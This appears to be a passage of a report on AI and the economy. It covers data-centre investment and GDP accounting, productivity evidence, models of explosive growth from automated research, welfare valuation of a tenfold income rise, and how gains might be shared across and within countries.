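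A large time saving on one task can also be a small saving on the whole job. A developer who spends a third of the week writing code and then does it in half the time frees a sixth of the week, provided that nobody has to wait for a review or a decision. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives such bottlenecks as one reason why large gains in experiments may produce only small gains for a firm. It also notes that results for information work may not carry over to sectors such as construction. The multiplication accounts for differences between sectors by weighting each task by its share of GDP, but it handles bottlenecks badly because it assumes that firms can use every saved hour.

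### Growth from building data centres

Apart from any hours it saves, AI already affects GDP through companies' spending on the buildings and computers that run it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026).

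Most of that money doesn't add to American GDP. Statisticians count the whole investment and then subtract imports, so a chip from Taiwan has no net effect on GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $75 million of that goes on imported computers, American GDP rises by $25 million. The other $75 million counts as output in the countries that made the computers.

This is why estimates of AI's contribution to American growth in 2025 differed so much. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports figures of 92 percent, 39 percent and as little as zero, and attributes most of the disagreement to how imports are treated. Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote Goldman's 7 percent forecast in 2023, was among those who said "basically zero". His two positions are compatible because the forecast was about the effects of using AI, while his 2025 estimate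 was about building data centres. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025* cites an estimate in between, from the analyst Joseph Politano, who attributed 0.2 points of that year's 2.2 percent growth to AI investment.

Estimates for 2026 still range widely:

- Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above that trend, but about 1 point of it went on imported equipment. GDP was about 0.3 percent higher as a result, after more than two years of building.
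- Wells Fargo, a bank, estimated that AI spending accounted for about a quarter of American growth over the past year, even after subtracting imports, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A and I* (2026).
- Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo put the contribution of AI-related investment to recent growth at about 1.3 percentage points, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports.

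Slok's figure is hard to reconcile with Furman's if it is a yearly rate. Data-centre spending took more than two years to rise 1.3 percent of GDP above trend, even before subtracting imports. Slok may be including other kinds of investment, such as software, or measuring a single strong quarter.

The latest data favour the lower estimates. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, but investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to the economist Menzie Chinn in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The growth figure could still change. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices, and the next estimate is due on 23 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Third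 Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

Furman estimates that the AI boom in share prices has raised GDP about as much as construction has, because it makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. If both booms ended, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. Furman warns that a single model is not definitive.

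Some of the added output has displaced other investment. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), a report on the first estimate, noted that housing investment had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters while mortgage rates were high.

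None of this is evidence that AI makes anybody more productive, or that the investors will get their money back.

### Growth from using AI

If AI is making workers more productive, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should be rising faster, and it appears to be. Official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) show that American productivity outside farming has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The increase of 0.7 percentage points a year is in the middle of the forecasts above.

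However, the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Revised figures in the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) show productivity growth of 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 percent. Productivity growth therefore slowed while AI use was spreading quickly. The 3.6 percent in The Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes.

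Comparing industries gives the same impression. Soto and colleagues sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and business services, but that group's trend was similar before generative AI, and the gap between groups had not clearly widened. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, though it did find gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

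The simplest explanation is that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues report, although adoption is growing rapidly. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues described adoption as widespread but shallow. If AI cuts costs by 14.4 percent but has reached only 1 percent of the economy's work, the gain so far is 0.14 percent, spread over several years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has the features of technologies that raised productivity for decades, but that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

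Official statistics may also miss part of the gain. The American national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), who work at the agency that compiles the accounts, estimated its effect indirectly from industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity, but the result depended on how they set up the model. Output is especially hard to measure in services, because statisticians often infer it from revenue. If an accountant uses AI to do the same tax returns for half the price, revenue falls, and unless statisticians correct fully for the lower price, the accountant appears to have produced less.

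Furman believes a small productivity gain from AI has begun to appear "if you squint", but he calls the signs debatable. The official figures are too noisy to show whether he is right. When the government published the third-quarter numbers, it raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at an annual rate. That 0.7-point revision is ten times the yearly gain Acemoglu forecasts, so a gain as small as his forecast could go unnoticed for years. The largest forecasts are easier to test. If AI were already adding 1.8 points a year, everything else would have contributed only 0.3 points to the past year's productivity growth of 2.1 percent, far below the 1.5 percent a year before 2019.

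## Could AI make economies grow many times faster?

The ten-year forecasts add up one-off savings, which economists call level effects. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate, and over a long period it adds far more to the size of the economy. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years. A one-off gain of 10 percent on top of that would make it 3 times as large, while a growth rate of 3 percent would make it 4.4 times as large.

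Some economists expect AI to raise the growth rate because it might do research as well as production. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains why research matters for growth in a talk, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025). A computer makes one worker more productive, but a vaccine design can protect billions of people. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, which grows with the number of people looking for new ones. Ideas also get harder to find, so a country needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same pace. American income per person has grown close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet changed the economy.

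No country can quickly increase its number of researchers, because people take decades to raise and train. If AI could do their work, a country could build as many AI researchers as it could afford and pay for them out of the growth they produced.

### The feedback loop

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, set out the loop in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) with two equations:

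Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Y is output, A is technology and K is everything that investment can build. Today that means machines and buildings, but if AI can replace workers, K also includes the AI that does their work. β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent. I is research spending, λ measures how much discovery speeds up when research spending rises, and φ measures how much harder discovery gets as technology improves.

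Suppose a lucky discovery raises output by 1 percent, and people go on investing the same share of their income. K eventually rises by 1 percent, which adds β percent to output. Research spending also rises by 1 percent, which lifts technology by λ/φ percent before the growing difficulty of finding ideas cancels out the extra effort. The first gain of 1 percent therefore leads to another of β + λ/φ percent, which leads to another in turn. If β + λ/φ is less than 1, each gain is smaller than the one before and the gains die out. If it is more than 1, each gain is larger and growth speeds up without limit.

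λ/φ is about 0.32 in Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data on American productivity. Investment today can't produce more workers, so β is roughly one third and the sum is 0.65. The discovery leads to further gains of 0.65, 0.43 and 0.28 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.9 percent. If AI could do all the work, β would be close to 1, because twice as many machines and twice as many workers should produce twice as much, and the sum would be 1.32. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition holds whenever β is above 0.68, so AI wouldn't have to be able to do all the work.

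"Without limit" describes the equations, but in the real economy something they leave out would eventually become scarce. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a review of such models, distinguishes three outcomes: a permanent rise in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought; a growth rate that keeps rising; and output that becomes infinite on a particular date. The last two come from a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which AI that automates research can produce explosive growth unless some essential tasks resist automation.

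Meeting the condition also doesn't determine how quickly growth explodes. In the simplest version of such a loop, with growth starting at 3 percent a year, the explosion takes over 300 years if the loop strength is 1.1 and about 33 years if it is 2.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what happens if AI adds workers but no new ideas. They estimate that about $15,000 of computing hardware could match the calculations of one human brain. If that were enough to do an average worker's job, and people saved a fifth of their income, output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If a worker's job required ten times as much computing, explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 prices, although hardware has been getting cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

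### How much work AI would have to take over

Growth might become explosive long before AI can do everything. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, if tasks can replace one another fairly easily, AI would have to take over about half of the work people do now for this to happen. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8 percent would be enough to double growth.

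*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) gives a lower figure because it models research on algorithms and on chips separately, and past effort in chip research has produced far larger gains than effort elsewhere. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. In one of the paper's simulations, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

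Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the decision to invest. Spending on chips and AI research determines how much computing power exists, computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers can do them, and the extra output pays for more spending. In the model, building too fast costs extra and energy can run short. A single planner chooses investment for the good of everyone and usually knows exactly how AI will develop. Real investors don't know this, but an optional setting adds uncertainty, which should make investment more cautious. Because the planner has no competitors, the model can't show whether a race would speed things up. It also leaves out shortages of training data.

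The 13 percent threshold and the six-year simulation both depend on the assumption that cheap work in one task can make up for slow work in another, which many economists doubt.

### Weak links

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At an elasticity of one half, if a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by only about 5 percent. Such tasks are complements, like bricks and roofs, and the scarcest one limits how much the others can add to output.

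Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti calculate what this does to AI's contribution in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If AI does a share s of all tasks, measured by cost, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Suppose σ is one half and AI does 20 percent of tasks. The exponent is then 1, and output rises to 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times its old level. At this elasticity, 1/output is a sum of terms, one for each task, in proportion to the task's cost. Free and unlimited work removes a fifth of that sum. So AI that is infinitely good at a fifth of the economy's work raises output by only a quarter.

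| Share of tasks AI does for nothing | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 20% | 1.10 times | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 33% (roughly all office work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

To produce the tenfold rise in output that Russell has in mind, AI would have to do 90 percent of tasks for free if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and 99.5 percent if it is 0.3.

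The formula assumes that the amount of work going into the other tasks stays the same. If the people and machines that used to do the 20 percent of tasks taken over by AI moved to the remaining tasks, and were just as good at them, output would rise by 56 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu include this shift, so at an elasticity of one half they find that automating 90 percent of tasks raises output a hundredfold, while Jones and Tonetti's formula gives tenfold. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the smaller figure is the better guide to the first years and the larger one to later decades.

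Economists don't agree on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those describe how easily firms swap capital for labour, which isn't quite the same as swapping one task for another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. By their estimate, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. If tasks substituted for one another as easily as Davidson and colleagues assume, capital's share would have risen roughly in step with automation. Their estimate of automation is rough, since Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic".

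Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links matter, but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The results of Jones and Tonetti's simulations also depend on that speed. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income stays finite if people must always do some of the essential tasks.

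The weak-links argument is strongest against the AI that firms can buy now, which is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. General-purpose AI could by definition learn every task, so it would have no weak links of its own. The argument would apply to general-purpose AI only through limits that greater intelligence wouldn't remove.

### Land, energy, time and taste

Land and energy are the most obvious limits. If fixed resources matter a lot, doubling all the machines and workers won't double output, and β falls below 1. The loop fails only if β is below 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu note that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before either limit stopped it, even with no gain in efficiency.

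Even with plenty of sunlight, solar farms may be slow to build. The best precedent for a large economy building capital quickly is China, which grew around 10 percent a year, with peaks near 15 percent, and had the advantage of copying existing technology. Explosive growth would have to be about twice as fast as China's peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would help with the construction, which is plausible but depends more on assumptions about robots than about software.

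Adoption also takes time. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took decades to change the economy, because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work around them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a delay would mostly postpone the growth. When tasks are complements, the last ones are the most valuable to automate, because they limit what all the others can produce. Steady automation would then bring slow growth for years and very fast growth near the end. They think the delay is unlikely to exceed about 30 to 40 years.

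Their 30 percent definition can also make growth below that rate look slower than it is. In their example, output rises ten-thousandfold over 80 years, or about 12 percent a year, which wouldn't count as explosive.

Finally, people may prefer humans to do some kinds of work. Any phone can beat the best human chess player, Jones notes, yet chess has never been more popular. He expects people to keep paying for human musicians and footballers, and the same may be true of nurses and teachers. Going by the table above, if people insisted on human work for 5 percent of tasks, output could rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and 3.6-fold at 0.3. Both limits would be higher if everyone moved into the remaining jobs. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at that work, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. A preference for human service could therefore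 keep explosive growth from continuing forever but still allow the tenfold rise, if tasks aren't too hard to substitute for one another.

### Forecasts of the growth rate

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted that AI will raise American economic growth from about 2 percent a year to between 10 and 15 percent, according to *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 article in The Korea Times. Elon Musk expects growth of more than 4 percent as early as 2027. Both run companies that sell AI, and investors pay more for a company whose product might transform the economy.

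The article, whose author leads a research group at Oxford, calls such predictions "an illusion, if not a delusion". It argues that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality, and that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, about 20 percent of the economy, would raise total output by only 20 percent. Weak links would make the gain smaller, 11 to 13 percent at an elasticity of substitution of one half. But the argument depends on the assumption that AI will never be much use for laying bricks or looking after the old, and the disagreement with Amodei is largely about that.

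Economists as a group expect growth much closer to past rates. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 1.7 to 2 percent that official and private forecasters typically expect.

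Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, with robots able to help in any home or factory. This is close to general-purpose AI, yet economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 61 percent on average, so doubt about the technology doesn't fully explain the low forecast. Experts disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, so the rapid progress in AI since the survey probably wouldn't change the forecasts much by itself.

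| Forecast | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold rise at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, about even odds this century | 30% or more | 9 or fewer |
| Amodei, United States | 10 to 15% | 16 to 24 |
| Musk, United States, 2027 | Over 4% | Under 59 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 67 |
| Karger and colleagues, median of every group | 2.5% | 93 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues, 2075 | 2.5% | 93 |

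In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30 percent, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Such odds are judgements, since no economy has ever grown by 30 percent a year for long and nobody can check the models against a real example.

### Evidence from AI research itself

Researchers can now test one link in the loop, from better AI to faster AI research. METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with software developers, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

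Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

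The estimate could be off in either direction, and METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't judge these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

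Staff who used the newest internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, and its earlier trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. But if the answers are even partly right, weak links would produce the gap between 12 and 2. Researchers who can write code almost instantly still have to wait for training runs, and people still direct the work.

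A doubling is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. That depends on whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If it doesn't compound, Anthropic's progress is faster than before but steady.

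In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could keep progress accelerating. It gives about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for building more chips. These figures also rest on judgement. The software loop has the lowest odds, though it could run fastest because it needs no new factories.

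### What the data would show first

If the fast-growth view is right, the first signs should appear at AI companies. Their rate of progress would rise from twice the old pace to three and then four times, while training computation grew no faster than before. If progress stayed at twice the old pace, that would be evidence against a self-sustaining loop.

Chips would be the next place to look for signs of faster growth, because Davidson and colleagues find that automating chip research has such a large effect. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the cost of computation has halved about every two and a half years. If it halved every year for several years, that would be hard to explain without AI doing much of the chip design. Discoveries per dollar should then rise in other fields, after decades of decline.

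Explosive growth would also require each dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output, according to Davidson and colleagues. Investors' money can hide a shortfall for years, so the useful comparison is between what customers pay for AI and what it costs to build and run.

AI could change how income is divided before it changes GDP. According to Jones, the share of American GDP that goes to computers fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over the 25 years to 2025, because prices dropped faster than use grew. If AI were replacing workers across the economy without running into bottlenecks, that share should rise and the share going to wages should fall.

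GDP growth would probably be the last thing to speed up. In the simulation where AI continues the historical pattern, the paths with and without full automation look the same for 75 years. The fast simulation is easier to check because it starts in 2020, with growth of 4.2 percent a year. American output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, so the American economy is already well behind that simulation.

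## How much better off would people be if world income rose tenfold?

Russell's $13.5 quadrillion estimate counts an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone. Most economists think an extra dollar benefits people less the more they already have, a pattern called diminishing marginal utility. A farmer on $2,000 a year might spend another $1,000 on school fees and a new roof, while a surgeon on $200,000 might not notice it. The value of a tenfold rise in income therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, and on who receives that income.

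### Ten times the income for one person

A tenfold rise would take a person on the average world income from about $10,100 a year, by Russell's figures, to about $100,000. A common assumption is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 would then add as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, although the second step takes five times as many dollars. A tenfold rise is a little more than three doublings.

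Economists convert this gain back into money by asking how many dollars would do the same good if each one mattered as much as the first extra dollar. The answer is the old income multiplied by the natural logarithm of the new income divided by the old. For this person it comes to about $23,200 a year, a quarter of the actual rise of $89,900. For the whole world, in trillions of dollars a year, it is:

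76 × ln(750/76) = 174

So a gain of $674 trillion a year in output is worth about $174 trillion.

The logarithm may overstate the gain. Economists use the Greek letter η (eta) for the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 percent, and the logarithm corresponds to an η of 1. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) put η at 1.5, with a margin of error that excludes 1, using evidence that included insurance purchases and the income tax schedule. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundredth as much to a person with ten times the income, and the world's yearly gain is 76 − 76²/750, or about $68 trillion.

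| How fast extra income loses value | Yearly gain, $ trillion | Present value at 5%, $ quadrillion | Present value at 2%, $ quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Russell) | 674 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| η = 1 (logarithm) | 174 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| η = 1.5 | 104 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| η = 2 | 68 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Even $1.4 quadrillion is a large gain, about eleven years of current world output. But a high η caps the gain. If η is 2, the yearly gain cannot exceed $76 trillion, the world's total starting income, however rich people become. Raising income a thousandfold would be worth only 11 percent more than raising it tenfold, so the explosive growth that some models predict would add little to human welfare after the first few years.

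### A discount rate that depends on growth

The table uses two discount rates because the usual 5 percent is probably too high for the rows that allow for diminishing value. The standard formula for the rate at which a society should discount future income is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here ρ (rho) is pure impatience, or how much less people value wellbeing just because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth of income per person. If ρ is 2 percent, η is 1.5 and g is 2 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent.

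In that example, 3 of the 5 percentage points allow for richer people in the future needing the money less. The logarithm already accounts for that, so discounting the $174 trillion at 5 percent counts it twice. The rate should include only ρ, the part that reflects impatience. At 2 percent, the present value is $8.7 quadrillion. At 1 percent it is $17.4 quadrillion, more than Russell's figure. Some philosophers see no reason to give people's wellbeing less weight because they were born later, and would choose a rate closer to zero.

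With logarithmic utility, multiplying any income by ten adds the same amount of wellbeing, so the gain also doesn't depend on how fast the world would have grown without AI, as long as the world with AI stays ten times richer. In Russell's version, by contrast, the assumption about ordinary growth can change the total by more than $20 quadrillion.

The Ramsey rule also implies that no fixed discount rate suits a change this large. Governments can use one rate for a bridge because a bridge hardly changes anyone's income. If world output rose tenfold in ten years, it would grow by about 26 percent a year, and with a ρ of 2 percent and an η of 1, the discount rate would be about 28 percent. A dollar received at the end of the decade would be worth about 8 cents at the start, compared with 61 cents at a steady 5 percent rate.

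### Why sharing matters so much

In Russell's scenario everyone reaches $100,000, so the poorest people gain the most. Supporters of his estimate can reasonably reply that a calculation for one person on the average income leaves this out.

In a world of two people, one earns $2,000 a year and the other $18,000, so the average is $10,000. Output then rises tenfold, which adds an average of $90,000 per person. The table shows the average value of that gain per person, where one dollar of value is what an extra dollar is worth to someone earning $10,000.

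| Who gets the extra income | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation for one person on the average | $23,000 | $9,000 |
| Both people reach $100,000 | $28,100 | $26,800 |
| Each person's income rises tenfold | $23,000 | $25,000 |
| The richer person gets all of it | $12,000 | $2,500 |

Under equal sharing, the calculation for the average person understates the benefit by about a fifth when η is 1 and by two thirds when η is 2, so the reply is strongest against people who most doubt the value of extra money. But a higher η also makes unequal sharing much worse. When η is 2, the same increase in output is worth almost eleven times as much if both people reach $100,000 as if the richer one takes all the extra income.

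These figures are uncertain because most evidence on η comes from people in rich countries. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), researchers know little about the value of extra income to people who live on less than about $14,000 a year or more than about $140,000. Most of the world's people live on less than $14,000. Hammitt (2026) adds that there is no objective way to compare different people's wellbeing, so the weight given to a poor person's dollar is partly a judgment.

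### Which countries would gain

So far the benefits of AI are going mainly to countries that are already rich. In some of them two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The title refers to the nineteenth century, when some countries industrialised and others did not. UNDP describes almost no income gap between regions in 1800 and a vast one by 1900.

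Unequal access to computing power is part of the reason. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxes on AI use, describes a "Compute North" of countries with priority access to advanced chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" of countries that have to rent computing power. Renting is enough for most uses, but it requires reliable internet and electricity, and hundreds of millions of people still have no electricity at home.

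*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF study by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates what such differences would do to output over ten years. In its more optimistic case, AI raises output by 5.4 percent in the United States, 3.0 percent in the Asian group that includes India, and 2.7 percent in low-income countries. The gain is about $5,100 a year for each person in the United States and about $84 for each person in India. With logarithmic utility, the Indian's gain in welfare is a little over half the American's, because an extra dollar adds more to welfare at an income of $2,813 than at an American income.

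Cerutti and colleagues also modelled a world in which poorer countries other than China have trouble getting chips and data, which halves their productivity gains. In that case, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better schools, networks and laws in poorer countries would narrow the gap but not close it.

The gap in their baseline, where every country has full access, exists mainly because today's AI does office work. AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people farm or work with their hands. General-purpose AI could also harvest crops and sew shirts. Poor countries could then benefit more from using it, but competition from it could also hurt their workers more.

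### Countries that export cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model how a country can become poorer while the world gets richer. In their model, a developing country owns no capital and exports simple, labour-intensive goods such as textiles. Rich countries combine those goods with their capital to make everything else. A new technology then lets capital do some of the work. World output rises, which increases demand for labour, but labour's share of output falls. If it falls far enough, the developing country becomes poorer.

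Suppose world output is $100 and workers earn $60 of it. A developing country with a quarter of the workers earns $15. If automation raises output by 10 percent to $110 but cuts labour's share from 60 to 50 percent, workers earn $55 in total and the country earns $13.75, about 8 percent less than before.

The country loses only if the fall in labour's share outweighs the growth in output, and in the model that happens unless capital is already very plentiful relative to labour. Over time, firms also build more capital, which can raise wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz find that wages can stay lower even then if land and natural resources are scarce enough.

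A government could tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but no institution can do that between countries. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent. Poor countries that caught up mostly did it through trade. South Korea, for example, long relied on exports made at a fraction of rich countries' labour costs, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* recounts.

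That route may already be narrowing. In earlier cases, factories automated after wages had risen and workers had more education, but Bangladesh's factories are automating while labour is still cheap, according to *AI could keep poor countries poor*. Poor countries could export services instead, and an accountant in Manila can already work for a firm overseas. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI could give firms less reason to send such work abroad.

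A country can also lose income when AI affects jobs in other countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) measures how much of the work in 141 countries AI could affect. Tajikistan's own jobs are less exposed than average, but Tajik workers in Russia, where jobs are very exposed, send home money equal to 37 percent of Tajikistan's GDP. With that income counted, Tajikistan is more exposed than average.

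A poor country doesn't have to lose, though. Kenya's M-Pesa payment system gave people savings and loans by phone before most of them had a bank branch nearby, and Cerutti and colleagues cite it to show how a country can skip a stage of development. UNDP reports that nearly 70 percent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, although a far smaller share of the population uses AI there than in rich countries. A village without a doctor has more to gain from good medical advice on a phone than a city full of hospitals does. These benefits don't depend on exports, so a country could lose factory jobs and still end up healthier and better educated.

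### Who owns the machines

A country's GDP includes profits that go to owners abroad. Suppose a country's output rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion because foreign companies run AI systems there, and those companies take $850 billion of it. GDP has risen tenfold, but residents' income has risen by 50%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models this case and notes that, for inequality within the country, it makes no difference whether the gains go to foreign owners or to AI systems that act on their own behalf.

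Ownership matters within countries too. If an AI system can do a job as well as a person, employers have little reason to pay a person much more than the system costs to run. Wages would then depend on the price of computing power, except in jobs where customers want a human. Most people live on wages and own few shares, so they would depend on taxes and transfers for their part of the gain.

The evidence on today's AI is more mixed. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) conclude in *AI Adoption and Inequality* that AI could narrow inequality, because it mainly disrupts well-paid work, and also widen it through a separate effect. An AI that drafts contracts, for example, may reduce the pay gap between lawyers and cleaners while making shareholders richer than both. General-purpose AI would weaken the narrowing effect because it could also do the cleaners' work.

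### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP records what people pay, and people pay little or nothing for much of what AI provides. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. To measure it for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and four colleagues asked American adults how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average answer was $124.50 and the median was $11.40, so a small number of users account for most of the value. For 115 million users the total comes to $172 billion a year, well above what AI companies earn from these tools in the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, about 0.6 percent of American GDP.

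GDP is also a poor measure of the gains from new goods. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of an economy that produces only food and makes 5 percent more of it every year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of concerts grows by only 1 percent a year. Statisticians calculate growth as an average across goods, weighted by spending. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a larger share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Yet people are better off than they would be without the invention, since they have just as much food and music as well.

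Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, concludes that richer countries are usually more prosperous, but that a future with faster GDP growth isn't always better than one with slower growth. Robots that produced unlimited amounts of things people already have would raise GDP but add little to wellbeing, while AI that invented many new things could raise wellbeing but add little to GDP.
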